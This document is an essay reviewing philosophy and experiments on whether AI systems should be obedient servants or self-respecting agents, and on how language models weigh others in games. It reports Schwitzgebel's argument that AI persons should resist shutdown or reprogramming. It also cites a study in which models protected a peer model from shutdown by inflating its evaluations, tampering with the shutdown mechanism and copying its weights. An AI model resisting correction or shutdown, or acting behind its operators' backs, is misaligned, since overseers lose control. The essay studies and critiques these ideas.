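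People also make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 40 per cent. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should wait only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but that if the human is not, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch working.

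This makes the robot's obedience fragile. After twenty years with the same owner, it may be 99 per cent sure of what she wants. If she gives the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time, the robot should ignore her. Ignoring her might be fine if the robot's confidence is justified, but an off switch matters most when the robot is confident and wrong.

A machine that satisfied every wish might leave people unable to do anything for themselves. Russell thinks a well-designed machine would take into account that people don't want this in the long run and would sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

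### Whose wishes the machine serves

Suppose a poultry farmer asks an AI how to cut his costs. An AI that serves only him might tell him to keep twice as many birds in each shed. One that serves all humans would weigh the neighbours' dislike of the smell against the public's wish for cheap chicken, and might give the same advice. An AI that tries to do what is morally best would also count the suffering of the birds, whether or not any human cares about it.

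Russell intends his machine to serve people in general, but he considers it an open problem how the machine should weigh one person's preferences against another's. Some people want others to suffer, and some want to be richer than their neighbours, which not everyone can be. People's preferences also change, so a machine might satisfy them more easily by changing what people want than by giving them what they want now.

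Barnett, who argues for giving AIs legal rights, expects most obedient AIs to serve individual users. People hire workers to serve them rather than humanity, and he thinks they will choose AIs the same way. He notes that in 2019 gifts and charity made up only 3.1 per cent of a typical American household's spending. If AI makes people much richer, he expects them to keep spending most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. He doesn't think this is always bad, but animals might suffer as a result, and so might AIs if the capacity to suffer made them more productive.

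One reply is that people will run out of selfish things to buy once they are rich enough, and will then spend most of their money on moral causes. Barnett answers that we are already far richer than our ancestors, yet we don't obviously give away a larger share of our income. This is some evidence against the reply, though AI could make people richer by a much larger factor than past growth did. And even 3 per cent of an enormous income might prevent a lot of suffering, if preventing it is cheap.

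An assistant can be completely selfless and still behave as a selfish person would. Suppose two egoists each send an assistant to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each assistant cares only about its owner's points, so both defect and the owners get 1 point each, the same as if they had played the game themselves. For the owners to get 3 points each, the assistants would have to care about both owners or be able to make a binding agreement.

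### The machine as master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that we should not want to be anyone's pets, however kind the owner. He uses Pettit's account of the kindly master to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices as it pleased and we could not stop it.

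Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence, even if it always asked what they wanted before it acted. In his view, citizens are free under a government only if they can remove it as well as argue with it, and nobody could remove a superintelligence. He concludes that anyone who thinks research might produce one has a strong reason to stop that research.

Sparrow's objection has a good answer for less powerful systems. A hospital could use an AI to recommend operations, give every patient a right to refuse them, and let doctors overrule the AI or switch it off. The patients would have no more to fear from it than from a surgeon who needs their consent. But a right protects people only if somebody can enforce it. If nobody but the AI were strong enough to enforce their rights, the patients would again depend on its goodwill.

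The philosopher Morgan Luck replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good God could still interfere in our lives, and we could not overthrow him. Luck thinks we should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nothing could stop us when there was good reason to. He imagines people so corrupted by luxury that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. An AI that could never act against human wishes would let them do it, and a better AI would step in.

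Luck's example shows that freedom isn't the only thing that matters, but Sparrow can accept this and still count domination as a serious loss. Luck also stipulates that the AI is right to interfere, but people living with a real one could not be sure that it would interfere only when it should. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

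Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize, wants AI to be in charge of us in roughly the way that Sparrow fears. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects any smart AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he thinks attempts to dominate it will fail. He wants developers to make it care about us as a mother cares about her baby, because this is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He also thinks most such AIs would choose to keep their maternal instincts, since they would not want us to die.

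Hinton later said that AI should be like a mother, not an assistant, because "you can't fire your mother". TechCentral.ie, which quotes the remark, objects that the metaphor is sexist because it treats care as feminine. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton also said that he did not know how to create maternal instincts in an AI.

The comparison also overstates how much control a baby has. His crying gets him fed because his mother cares about him, but he can't dismiss her or refuse a bath. This lack of control does him little harm, since he has no plans of his own yet and will grow up. Adults already have plans, and they would never outgrow a superintelligence. Mothers also tend to put their own children first, so a motherly AI might protect one family at the expense of another. Hinton's idea is more attractive if the alternative is an AI that we can't control and that doesn't care about us.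 But it would still leave us with an AI we can't shut down, which Russell's off switch is meant to prevent.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a kind of concern that suits relations between adults better than motherly care does. ("Clippy" is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.) He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and keep them in neat stacks at home. A utilitarian with enough power might have a reason to replace the paperclips with something that gives more pleasure. A nice neighbour leaves the paperclips alone, because she gives some weight to what other people want even if she sees no value in it. Carlsmith thinks liberal societies are built partly on this attitude, and he combines it with firm limits, such as a ban on torturing children in private.

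An AI with this attitude would respect a woman's refusal of an operation even if it was sure she was making a mistake. It would still have the power to operate, so Sparrow would not be satisfied, but the woman would have much less to fear from it than from an AI that cared only about her health. Carlsmith asks people to take the same attitude towards AIs with unusual but peaceful goals. He leans towards including even AIs that are not sentient, because he doubts that our idea of consciousness is clear enough to be given so much moral weight.

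### A servant too clever to instruct

A servant much more intelligent than its master might gain a master's power without wanting it. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, presents a series of short stories in which ants have somehow made humans want what ants want. In one story, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when an epidemic strikes. In another, they get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm them to have more to kill.

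The ants could avoid the farms by allowing only actions they can recognise. The humans could then lead a sick ant away from its colony but could not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies would die. The ants could instead let the humans do whatever ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. In that story, a human council tries to determine what ants would want and concludes, after some controversy, that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

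If ants give humans narrow instructions, they miss most of the help that humans could offer, but broad instructions leave all the important decisions to the humans. Russell's machine could be in the same position as the council, since it would have to infer what people want from behaviour that has nothing to do with the choices it faces. The analogy is probably too pessimistic about systems only somewhat more capable than we are, because people can follow explanations and ants can't. A patient can say she would rather stay awake than be free of pain without understanding the chemistry of the drug. But someone has to describe the options in terms she understands, and Conitzer thinks a superintelligence may have options that our concepts do not fit.

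Readers may also feel sorry for the humans in these stories, who spend their lives serving ants. Conitzer takes no position on whether an AI would have a similar complaint.

### The machine as servant

An AI would have such a complaint only if it had moral status, meaning that its own interests mattered morally. Sparrow's and Conitzer's arguments do not require AIs to have moral status, because they are about what happens to people and would apply equally to a machine with no inner life. Barnett's main point, that obedient AIs will mostly serve selfish wants, does not require it either, though his worry about AIs that suffer does.

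The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, discusses AIs with the same moral standing as human beings. His main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Her makers designed her to be devoted to a girl called Josie. Klara is intelligent and happy, and would gladly die to make Josie's life even modestly better. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be an atrocity to build her. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. He then argues:

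1. A safe and aligned AI cannot reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression.
2. An AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

The second premise rests on the value of self-respect. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror, all of whom deserve respect. It would be strange to recognise one of them as yourself and conclude that this passenger doesn't deserve it. He also thinks a soldier may admirably die to save a child, but would be mistaken to die to save the child's left hand or to spare a friend a 5 per cent risk of death. A perfectly safe and aligned AI would have to make even these mistaken sacrifices.

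Steve Petersen defends designing AI servants by comparing them to employees. If a person can decide after careful thought that washing dishes suits him, designers could create an AI that would reach the same conclusion in the same way. Schwitzgebel replies that the human dishwasher took the job for his own sake and will leave if his employer mistreats him. The dishwasher should also have had a childhood that left him free to explore other values and reject his parents'. A robot with the same freedom might happily wash dishes, but it would not be safe or aligned in Schwitzgebel's strict sense, because it would sometimes put its own interests first.

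Adam Bales argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy, even if they were not slaves. Petersen's defenders can answer that nobody chooses the desires they start with. A woman may love music because her parents played it at home, and we still consider that love her own. But she can lose interest in music, or decide that her parents were wrong about it. Klara's makers wanted her never to seriously question her devotion. Petersen's case would be stronger if Klara could learn about other lives, stop serving Josie without being punished, and still choose to stay.

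Klara's happiness may not justify making her devoted, even if her makers would not have created her otherwise. Schwitzgebel compares them to parents who have a child only on condition that they will painlessly kill him at the age of nine and spend the money on something else. The child may be glad to have lived, but his parents still wrong him. Russell has similar doubts about happy servants, and says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that we would not want to give human beings drugs that made them happy to serve us for ever.

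Yudkowsky's argument suggests a different defence, which works for an AI that can't suffer and has no other interests but fails for Klara. A servile agent gives its own interests less weight than they are owed. An AI with no interests is owed nothing, so it isn't undervaluing anything when it shows no concern for itself. Klara, however, has humanlike feelings, and she would give Josie a painkiller even if she needed it far more herself, as though her own pain mattered less.

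However, the objection to Klara does not support egoism. An impartial agent would also keep the painkiller, because it would respect itself as one person among others.

Schwitzgebel also demands more than self-respect seems to require. He thinks AI persons should be inclined to resist people who try to reprogram them or shut them down, using harmful means when warranted. But a pacifist who refuses to fight her oppressors does not necessarily lack self-respect. She may protest, stop working for them and tell everyone what they have done, and an AI could do the same. It would not be perfectly safe in Schwitzgebel's sense, since a strike harms people who rely on the strikers, but it would be far less dangerous than an AI willing to use violence. He could reply that an AI that never fought back would be easy to abuse, but that is a good reason to give it legal protection and somebody to complain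 to.

Designers may not know whether their AI has moral standing, and Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will settle the question within twenty years. He advises them not to make an AI safe and aligned unless they know it lacks humanlike standing. They can choose not to build systems whose standing is in doubt, so his advice doesn't imply that they should build a dangerous AI instead. He would allow an exception if a safe and aligned AI were the only way to save humanity.

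In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue that people should act as the parents of AI and gradually give it more independence. This reverses Hinton's picture, in which AI is the parent and humans are the babies. They fear that an AI might eventually rebel if people tried to control it forever. However, parents usually give independence to children who will be about as powerful as everyone else, which may not be true of an AI. One of the paper's criteria for an AI to be a subject is direct knowledge of its own mental states, and Mossakowski and Grass accept that nobody can verify this from outside. Developers would therefore have to rely on the AI's behaviour when deciding whether to give up control, and the AI might have reasons to fake that behaviour.

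### What developers write

AI companies now publish documents describing the character they want their models to have. In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants the model's helpfulness to come from something "more like self-assured generosity than anxious servility". It wants Claude to help because Claude cares about people, and not to think that its worth depends on being useful. It also doesn't want Claude to "put intrinsic value on obedience". Claude may argue with Anthropic and refuse work it considers wrong, but Anthropic asks it not to deceive or sabotage the people who legitimately oversee it, or resist if they shut it down or retrain it.

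Anthropic thus accepts part of Schwitzgebel's case for self-respect but rejects his claim that an AI person should be ready to rebel. The model it describes is most like the pacifist, who can refuse but will not fight. Unlike Russell's machine, this model has values of its own, and Anthropic wants Claude to accept correction even when it is confident that it is right. Russell's machine defers because it is unsure of itself, and may stop deferring when it becomes sure.

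In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

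This is closer to Russell's proposal, since the model's main task is to find out what people want and help them get it. It is also the kind of AI that Barnett expects people to buy. The model would probably advise the poultry farmer unless it counted crowding the birds as a harm to minimise. The emphasis on human agency fits Russell's view that a good machine sometimes leaves people to do things for themselves, such as tying their own shoelaces.

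Both documents describe what a company wants its model to be like, and the model may turn out differently. Both companies insist on human oversight, so neither wants a motherly AI that nobody can remove. This oversight answers Sparrow's objection for as long as it works, but it gives the companies a great deal of power. If a company changes its AI assistant's values overnight, a woman who runs her business with that assistant can do little unless she can switch to a rival or has a legal right to object.

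## How language models weigh themselves against others

A company may say it wants its model to care about others, but researchers can tell whether training had that effect only by observing the model's behaviour. They therefore put models in situations where helping somebody means giving something up, such as money in a game or progress on a task. In most of these experiments, the recipient is imaginary or another model.

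### Models that can help other models

In November 2026, Cassel and colleagues published a study of what they call "welfare regard", a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. This is altruism in the usual sense, except that the recipients are AI models, which may have no welfare. The researchers tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven simulated workplaces. In one, a model has six computing jobs that exactly fill the time available, and another agent can run nothing unless the model cancels some of them. In another, a reviewing program keeps insulting the work of an agent the model supervises. In a third, the model monitors a conversation in which one agent abuses another, and stepping in will leave about 30 other conversations unchecked. The table covers six of the workplaces. The first row gives the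 average share of its jobs that each model gave up, and the other rows give the share of sessions in which it helped.

| | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | Grok | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives up its own jobs** | 19% | 23% | 16% | 34% | 18% |
| **Shares testing capacity** | 36% | 95% | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| **Shares a purchasing budget** | 26% | 3% | 8% | 19% | 4% |
| **Consoles an insulted subordinate** | 69% | 16% | 45% | 1% | 34% |
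| **Steps in against abuse** | 68% | 24% | 62% | 97% | 56% |
| **Offers to help a struggling peer** | 3% | 3% | 29% | 0% | 12% |

Averaged across all seven settings, Claude showed regard 38 per cent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. But behaviour varied widely between settings. Grok, for example, almost never consoled anyone, yet it gave up the most jobs and was the most likely to step in against abuse.

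In the two sharing settings, whether a model shared depended heavily on the task. In the first, a model has just enough capacity to run its own six batches of software tests, and a quarter of that capacity would clear another agent's entire backlog of twelve smaller batches. In the second, a model can give up one of the six items on its shopping list to pay for all eight on another agent's list. An agent trying to get the most done for everyone would share in both. GPT-5.5 shared in 95 per cent of sessions in the first setting and 3 per cent in the second. The likely reason is that its instructions in the second were to complete its assigned purchases, while in the first they were only to do what the situation called for. When GPT-5.5 refused, the reason it gave was that it had to finish its list. Claude was just as sensitive to its instructions. In the testing setting, it nearly always shared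 when the prompt made it responsible for every agent's results, and almost never when its instructions were to look after its own service.

Some of Claude's behaviour is what we would expect from real concern. As a monitor, it always stepped in when doing so would leave no more than one other conversation unchecked, about half the time when it would leave 30, and 18 per cent of the time when it would leave 200. It also responded to distress. Claude almost never stopped its own work to reply when a peer wrote that a proof was "just not clicking", but it replied 95 per cent of the time when the peer wrote that it had been stuck for hours and was getting frustrated. The second message also made the peer's need for help clearer, so Claude may have been responding to that rather than to the frustration.

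Other results fit genuine concern less well. In the purchasing setting, Cassel and colleagues varied both the model asking for money and the name Claude saw. Claude paid in 55 per cent of sessions when it saw its own name and in 21 per cent when it saw GPT-5.5. Which model was really asking made no significant difference. Claude rarely gave the name as its reason, and usually said it was paying for efficiency or refusing in order to focus on its task. A bias towards one's own kind need not be selfish, since people also favour their families, but an agent that cared about its peers' welfare as such would have no reason to care about the name.

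In the seventh setting, a user asked the models to build experiments that might distress another model, for instance by giving it an impossible task and berating it for failing. The models sometimes protected the subject, for example by giving it a way to stop or by refusing to build the experiment. Claude did so in 56 per cent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 36 per cent and Kimi in 20 per cent. Claude expressed more concern for larger models, and in one case reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". When asked to build a test of emotional instability, Claude raised concerns in 38 per cent of cases if the user gave no motive and in 98 per cent if the user claimed to work on AI welfare.

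A model's concern for other models is not always good for people. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Potter and others in which all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown. They inflated its evaluations, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights elsewhere, against their operators' wishes. An AI that monitors other AIs would be less useful if it were altruistic in this way.

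### Turning up altruism inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether it becomes more generous. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They instructed it to answer 50 moral dilemmas altruistically or selfishly, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two kinds of answer. This difference is a vector, or list of numbers, that points from selfish answers towards altruistic ones. They then added multiples of the vector to the model's activity while it played games, without changing the prompt.

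In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Qwen gave $15 on average without the vector and $55 when Sun and Zhang added three times the vector. It also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting the vector had weaker effects, and subtracting a lot of it made the model more generous in some games. Selfishness in this model may therefore be something other than a lack of altruism.

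When a vector made the model sound more generous, its payments did not always rise as much. In one game, the model had cost the other player $100 and could choose how much to pay in compensation. Adding five times the vector tripled another model's ratings of how altruistic the answers sounded, but raised the payments by only half. In another game, the model could send money to someone who had betrayed it. Adding a vector for forgiveness made it sound more forgiving but send less. It recommended a modest sum, often about $30, as a careful way to rebuild trust.

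Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found similar ways to change the generosity of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave away 46 per cent of its money in the dictator game by default, but only 22 per cent when the prompt called it selfish. They identified internal features that differed between "selfish" and "generous" prompts and used them to steer the model in other games. In a trust game, a player can hand over money in the hope that the recipient will return some of it. Steering the model towards generosity raised its average investment from 16 to 43 per cent of its money, while steering it towards selfishness lowered the average to 3 per cent. The same steering hardly changed its answers to three numerical puzzles.

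The same features affected several games, which is better evidence of a general disposition than one generous choice would be. But the features may reflect the model's ability to play a generous or a selfish character, and switching it between those characters would not reveal its own disposition.

### Egoists and altruists in a simulated city

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 copies of a model in a simulated city of nine districts, each with room for 50. A resident's satisfaction peaks at 1 when the district is half full, with 25 residents. It falls by 0.04 for each resident below 25 and by 0.02 for each one above, so residents are more satisfied in a district of 30 than in a district of 20.

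This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose one district has 20 residents and another has 29. A resident who moves from the first to the second raises her satisfaction from 0.8 to 0.9. But the 19 people she leaves behind lose 0.04 each, and the 29 she joins lose 0.02 each, so total satisfaction falls by 1.24, even after counting her gain. If she later moves back, she loses 0.1 and the total rises by 1.24. Li and colleagues counted a move as egoistic if it lowered the total without lowering the mover's own satisfaction, and as altruistic if it raised the total without raising the mover's own satisfaction. All other moves counted as neither. They also tested what happened when residents could post messages on a public board.

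| | Egoistic, no board | Altruistic, no board | Egoistic, with board | Altruistic, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o1-mini** | 14.5% | 0.3% | 12.7% | 2.7% |
| **o3-mini** | 54.5% | 0.0% | 33.9% | 0.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.5% | 22.7% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 6.2% | 31.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 22.2% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 53.8% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 63.6% |

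Li and colleagues call the first three models "adaptive egoists", meaning that they put themselves first but become more altruistic under social influence, and the last three "altruistic optimizers". The second label fits better, since populations of DeepSeek and Gemini agents always reached the best possible arrangement, with 25 residents in every district, while the others never did. "Adaptive egoists" fits less well because Qwen made no egoistic moves until it had a message board, and the board made o3-mini less egoistic without making it altruistic at all.

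The altruists may not have sacrificed much either. In the best arrangement, everyone has a satisfaction of 1, so a patient egoist who expected the others to spread out might also accept a small loss now to reach it. The prompt also instructed every agent to consider the total as well as its own satisfaction, so a model that served the total was partly following instructions. These models are all old now, and their results are weak evidence about current ones.

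### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini were early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether such reasoning makes models less cooperative. In one experiment, a public-goods game, four players each choose between keeping their points and putting them into a common project, which doubles the points and divides them equally among all four. Each point contributed leaves the player half a point worse off and gives the other three half a point each. An egoist contributes nothing, while an agent that values others' points more than a third as much as its own contributes everything.

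Li and Shirado compared models from four companies with and without reasoning. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials of a single-round game.

| | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1)** | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| **Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash)** | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
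| **DeepSeek (V3 and R1)** | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| **Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet)** | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning made a large difference to the OpenAI and Google models but very little to Claude, and DeepSeek's models seldom cooperated with or without it. Because GPT-4o and o1 differ in other ways, the researchers also made GPT-4o reason step by step. With fifteen steps, it contributed in 33 per cent of trials of the public-goods game, down from 96 per cent. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to ensure self-interest. It may therefore have treated the game as one in which players are supposed to maximise their own points, as game theory textbooks usually assume.

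Groups of four then played the public-goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. Cooperation fell below 50 per cent in groups with two of each. Altruists often lose out to egoists in this way, but o1 also earned less in these groups than GPT-4o did in all-GPT-4o groups.

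The closest repeat with newer models is *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, played a twenty-round prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners that were either generous or extortionate. On average, the models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. Three older models without reasoning had cooperated with the generous partners in only 74 per cent of rounds. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make models less cooperative, although the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training.

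A sensible egoist would also cooperate with a generous partner in a long game, so the last round is more revealing. In that round, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation. The game adds 2 points to each payoff in the standard prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't change the incentives, so an agent that cares only about points still needs to value each of its partner's points at more than two thirds of one of its own to cooperate at the end. GPT-5.2 behaved like an egoist, and Claude behaved like a strong altruist or someone who follows a rule of repaying cooperation.

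de Melo and colleagues also gave the models a game in which cooperating is best for oneself whatever the other player does. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent, they harmed themselves as well as their partners, which neither an egoist nor an altruist would choose to do. Some of the defections in earlier experiments may likewise have been mistakes.

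Small changes in the set-up can also greatly affect how models behave. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 87 per cent of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma when given no history of earlier rounds, and in 25 per cent when given the last eighty. Three other models almost always cooperated, however much history they were given. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave models an explicit moral reason to cooperate and found that they often still didn't, particularly when cooperating lowered their own payoff.

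### Training models to care

If models can learn selfish play from human writing, developers may be able to train them out of it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi rewarded agents for playing games according to different moral theories. For example, a selfish agent's reward can be its own points, a utilitarian's can be everyone's points, and a rule-follower can lose reward for defecting against someone who has just cooperated.

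In the prisoner's dilemma, a utilitarian cooperates whatever the other player does, so a selfish agent can exploit it in every round. A rule-follower that otherwise plays for its own points behaves much like tit for tat. It is harder to exploit because its rule lets it defect against defectors, and it won't exploit the utilitarian, who always cooperates.

Tennant and her colleagues applied this method to a language model in 2024 and found that the model carried its moral training over to similar games. But *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games were too close to the training games to show that the model had learned anything general. A model that has learned to cooperate when it sees a table of points may not help a colleague who asks for computing time.

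In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to change how models represent other people. Their method draws on research suggesting that the brains of very altruistic people respond to other people's pain much as they do to their own. In the main test scenario, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal a valuable object, and Bob asks the model which room it is in. The model deceives him if it points him to the room with a cheap object instead.

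The training used pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one, the researchers asked the model which room it would suggest to itself if it wanted to steal the object. In the other, they asked which room it would suggest to Bob if Bob wanted to steal it. They then adjusted the model to make its internal activity more similar for the two prompts. The table shows how often three models deceived Bob.

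| | Before training | With an instruction to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral (7 billion parameters)** | 74% | 73% | 17% |
| **Gemma (27 billion)** | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| **CalmeRys (78 billion)** | 100% | 100% | 3% |

The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When they and Bob had seen the same object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always correctly said where Bob would think it was, and CalmeRys did so 95 per cent of the time. In a different story, about a treasure hunt, Gemma and CalmeRys stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him nearly every time.

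These effects are large, but a model that is honest with Bob isn't necessarily concerned for him. The training taught the models to answer him as they would answer themselves, and an agent wouldn't direct itself to the wrong room. A model could do this without caring whether Bob gets what he wants. Treating others like oneself can also be a mistake when they want different things, and honesty towards one person can harm another, as when a guard tells a burglar where the owner keeps the jewels.

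*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) proposes training for kindness more directly, by making a model maximise the rewards of everyone it knows. The model would estimate those rewards by assuming that other people are similar to itself. That assumption could lead to serious mistakes. For example, an AI that never gets tired might conclude that people don't need to sleep.

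### Generosity with nothing to lose

A person who gives away half of $100 in a laboratory goes home with $50 less, but a language model that gives away half of an imaginary $100 loses nothing, because it never had the money and couldn't have spent it. If the model has no interests, neither its generous choices nor its selfish ones in these experiments show how it weighs its interests against anyone else's.

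Experiments with real tasks only partly solve this problem. A model that cancels its own computing jobs gives up something it was trying to achieve. But the jobs presumably matter to whoever assigned them, and the purchasing budget belongs to a department. An employee who gives her department's money to a colleague may be kind, but she isn't making a sacrifice, and she may even be neglecting her duty. A refusal like GPT-5.5's could therefore come from loyalty to its employer rather than selfishness.

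A model may also give because people do, or because people say they should. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models gave more in the dictator game after sadness was induced in them, and describes this as a human-like shift. A model could learn such a pattern from human writing without feeling sad or caring about the recipient. But its giving needn't match what people do. GPT-4o split the money equally in 99 per cent of Li and Shirado's trials, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite an average gift of about 28 per cent for human players. Perhaps GPT-4o had learned what people consider fair rather than how they behave when the money is theirs.

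Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Cassel and colleagues found that their models mentioned being tested in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A dictator game is particularly easy to recognise because people outside experiments are rarely given $100 and asked how much of it a stranger should get.

Batson faced a similar problem with human motives, and changed the circumstances so that rival explanations predicted different behaviour. Researchers could do the same with models. Suppose a model is about to give another agent some of its testing capacity, then learns that a third agent with plenty to spare has already promised to supply it. If the model wanted the other agent to finish its work, it no longer has a reason to give and should return to its own task. If it has merely learned to share whenever asked,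 it will probably share anyway. Researchers could also test whether the model helps an agent that obviously needs capacity but hasn't asked for it. A model that passed both tests would seem to have the other agent's success as a goal, though perhaps only as a means to pleasing its users, and it might still have no welfare of its own to sacrifice.
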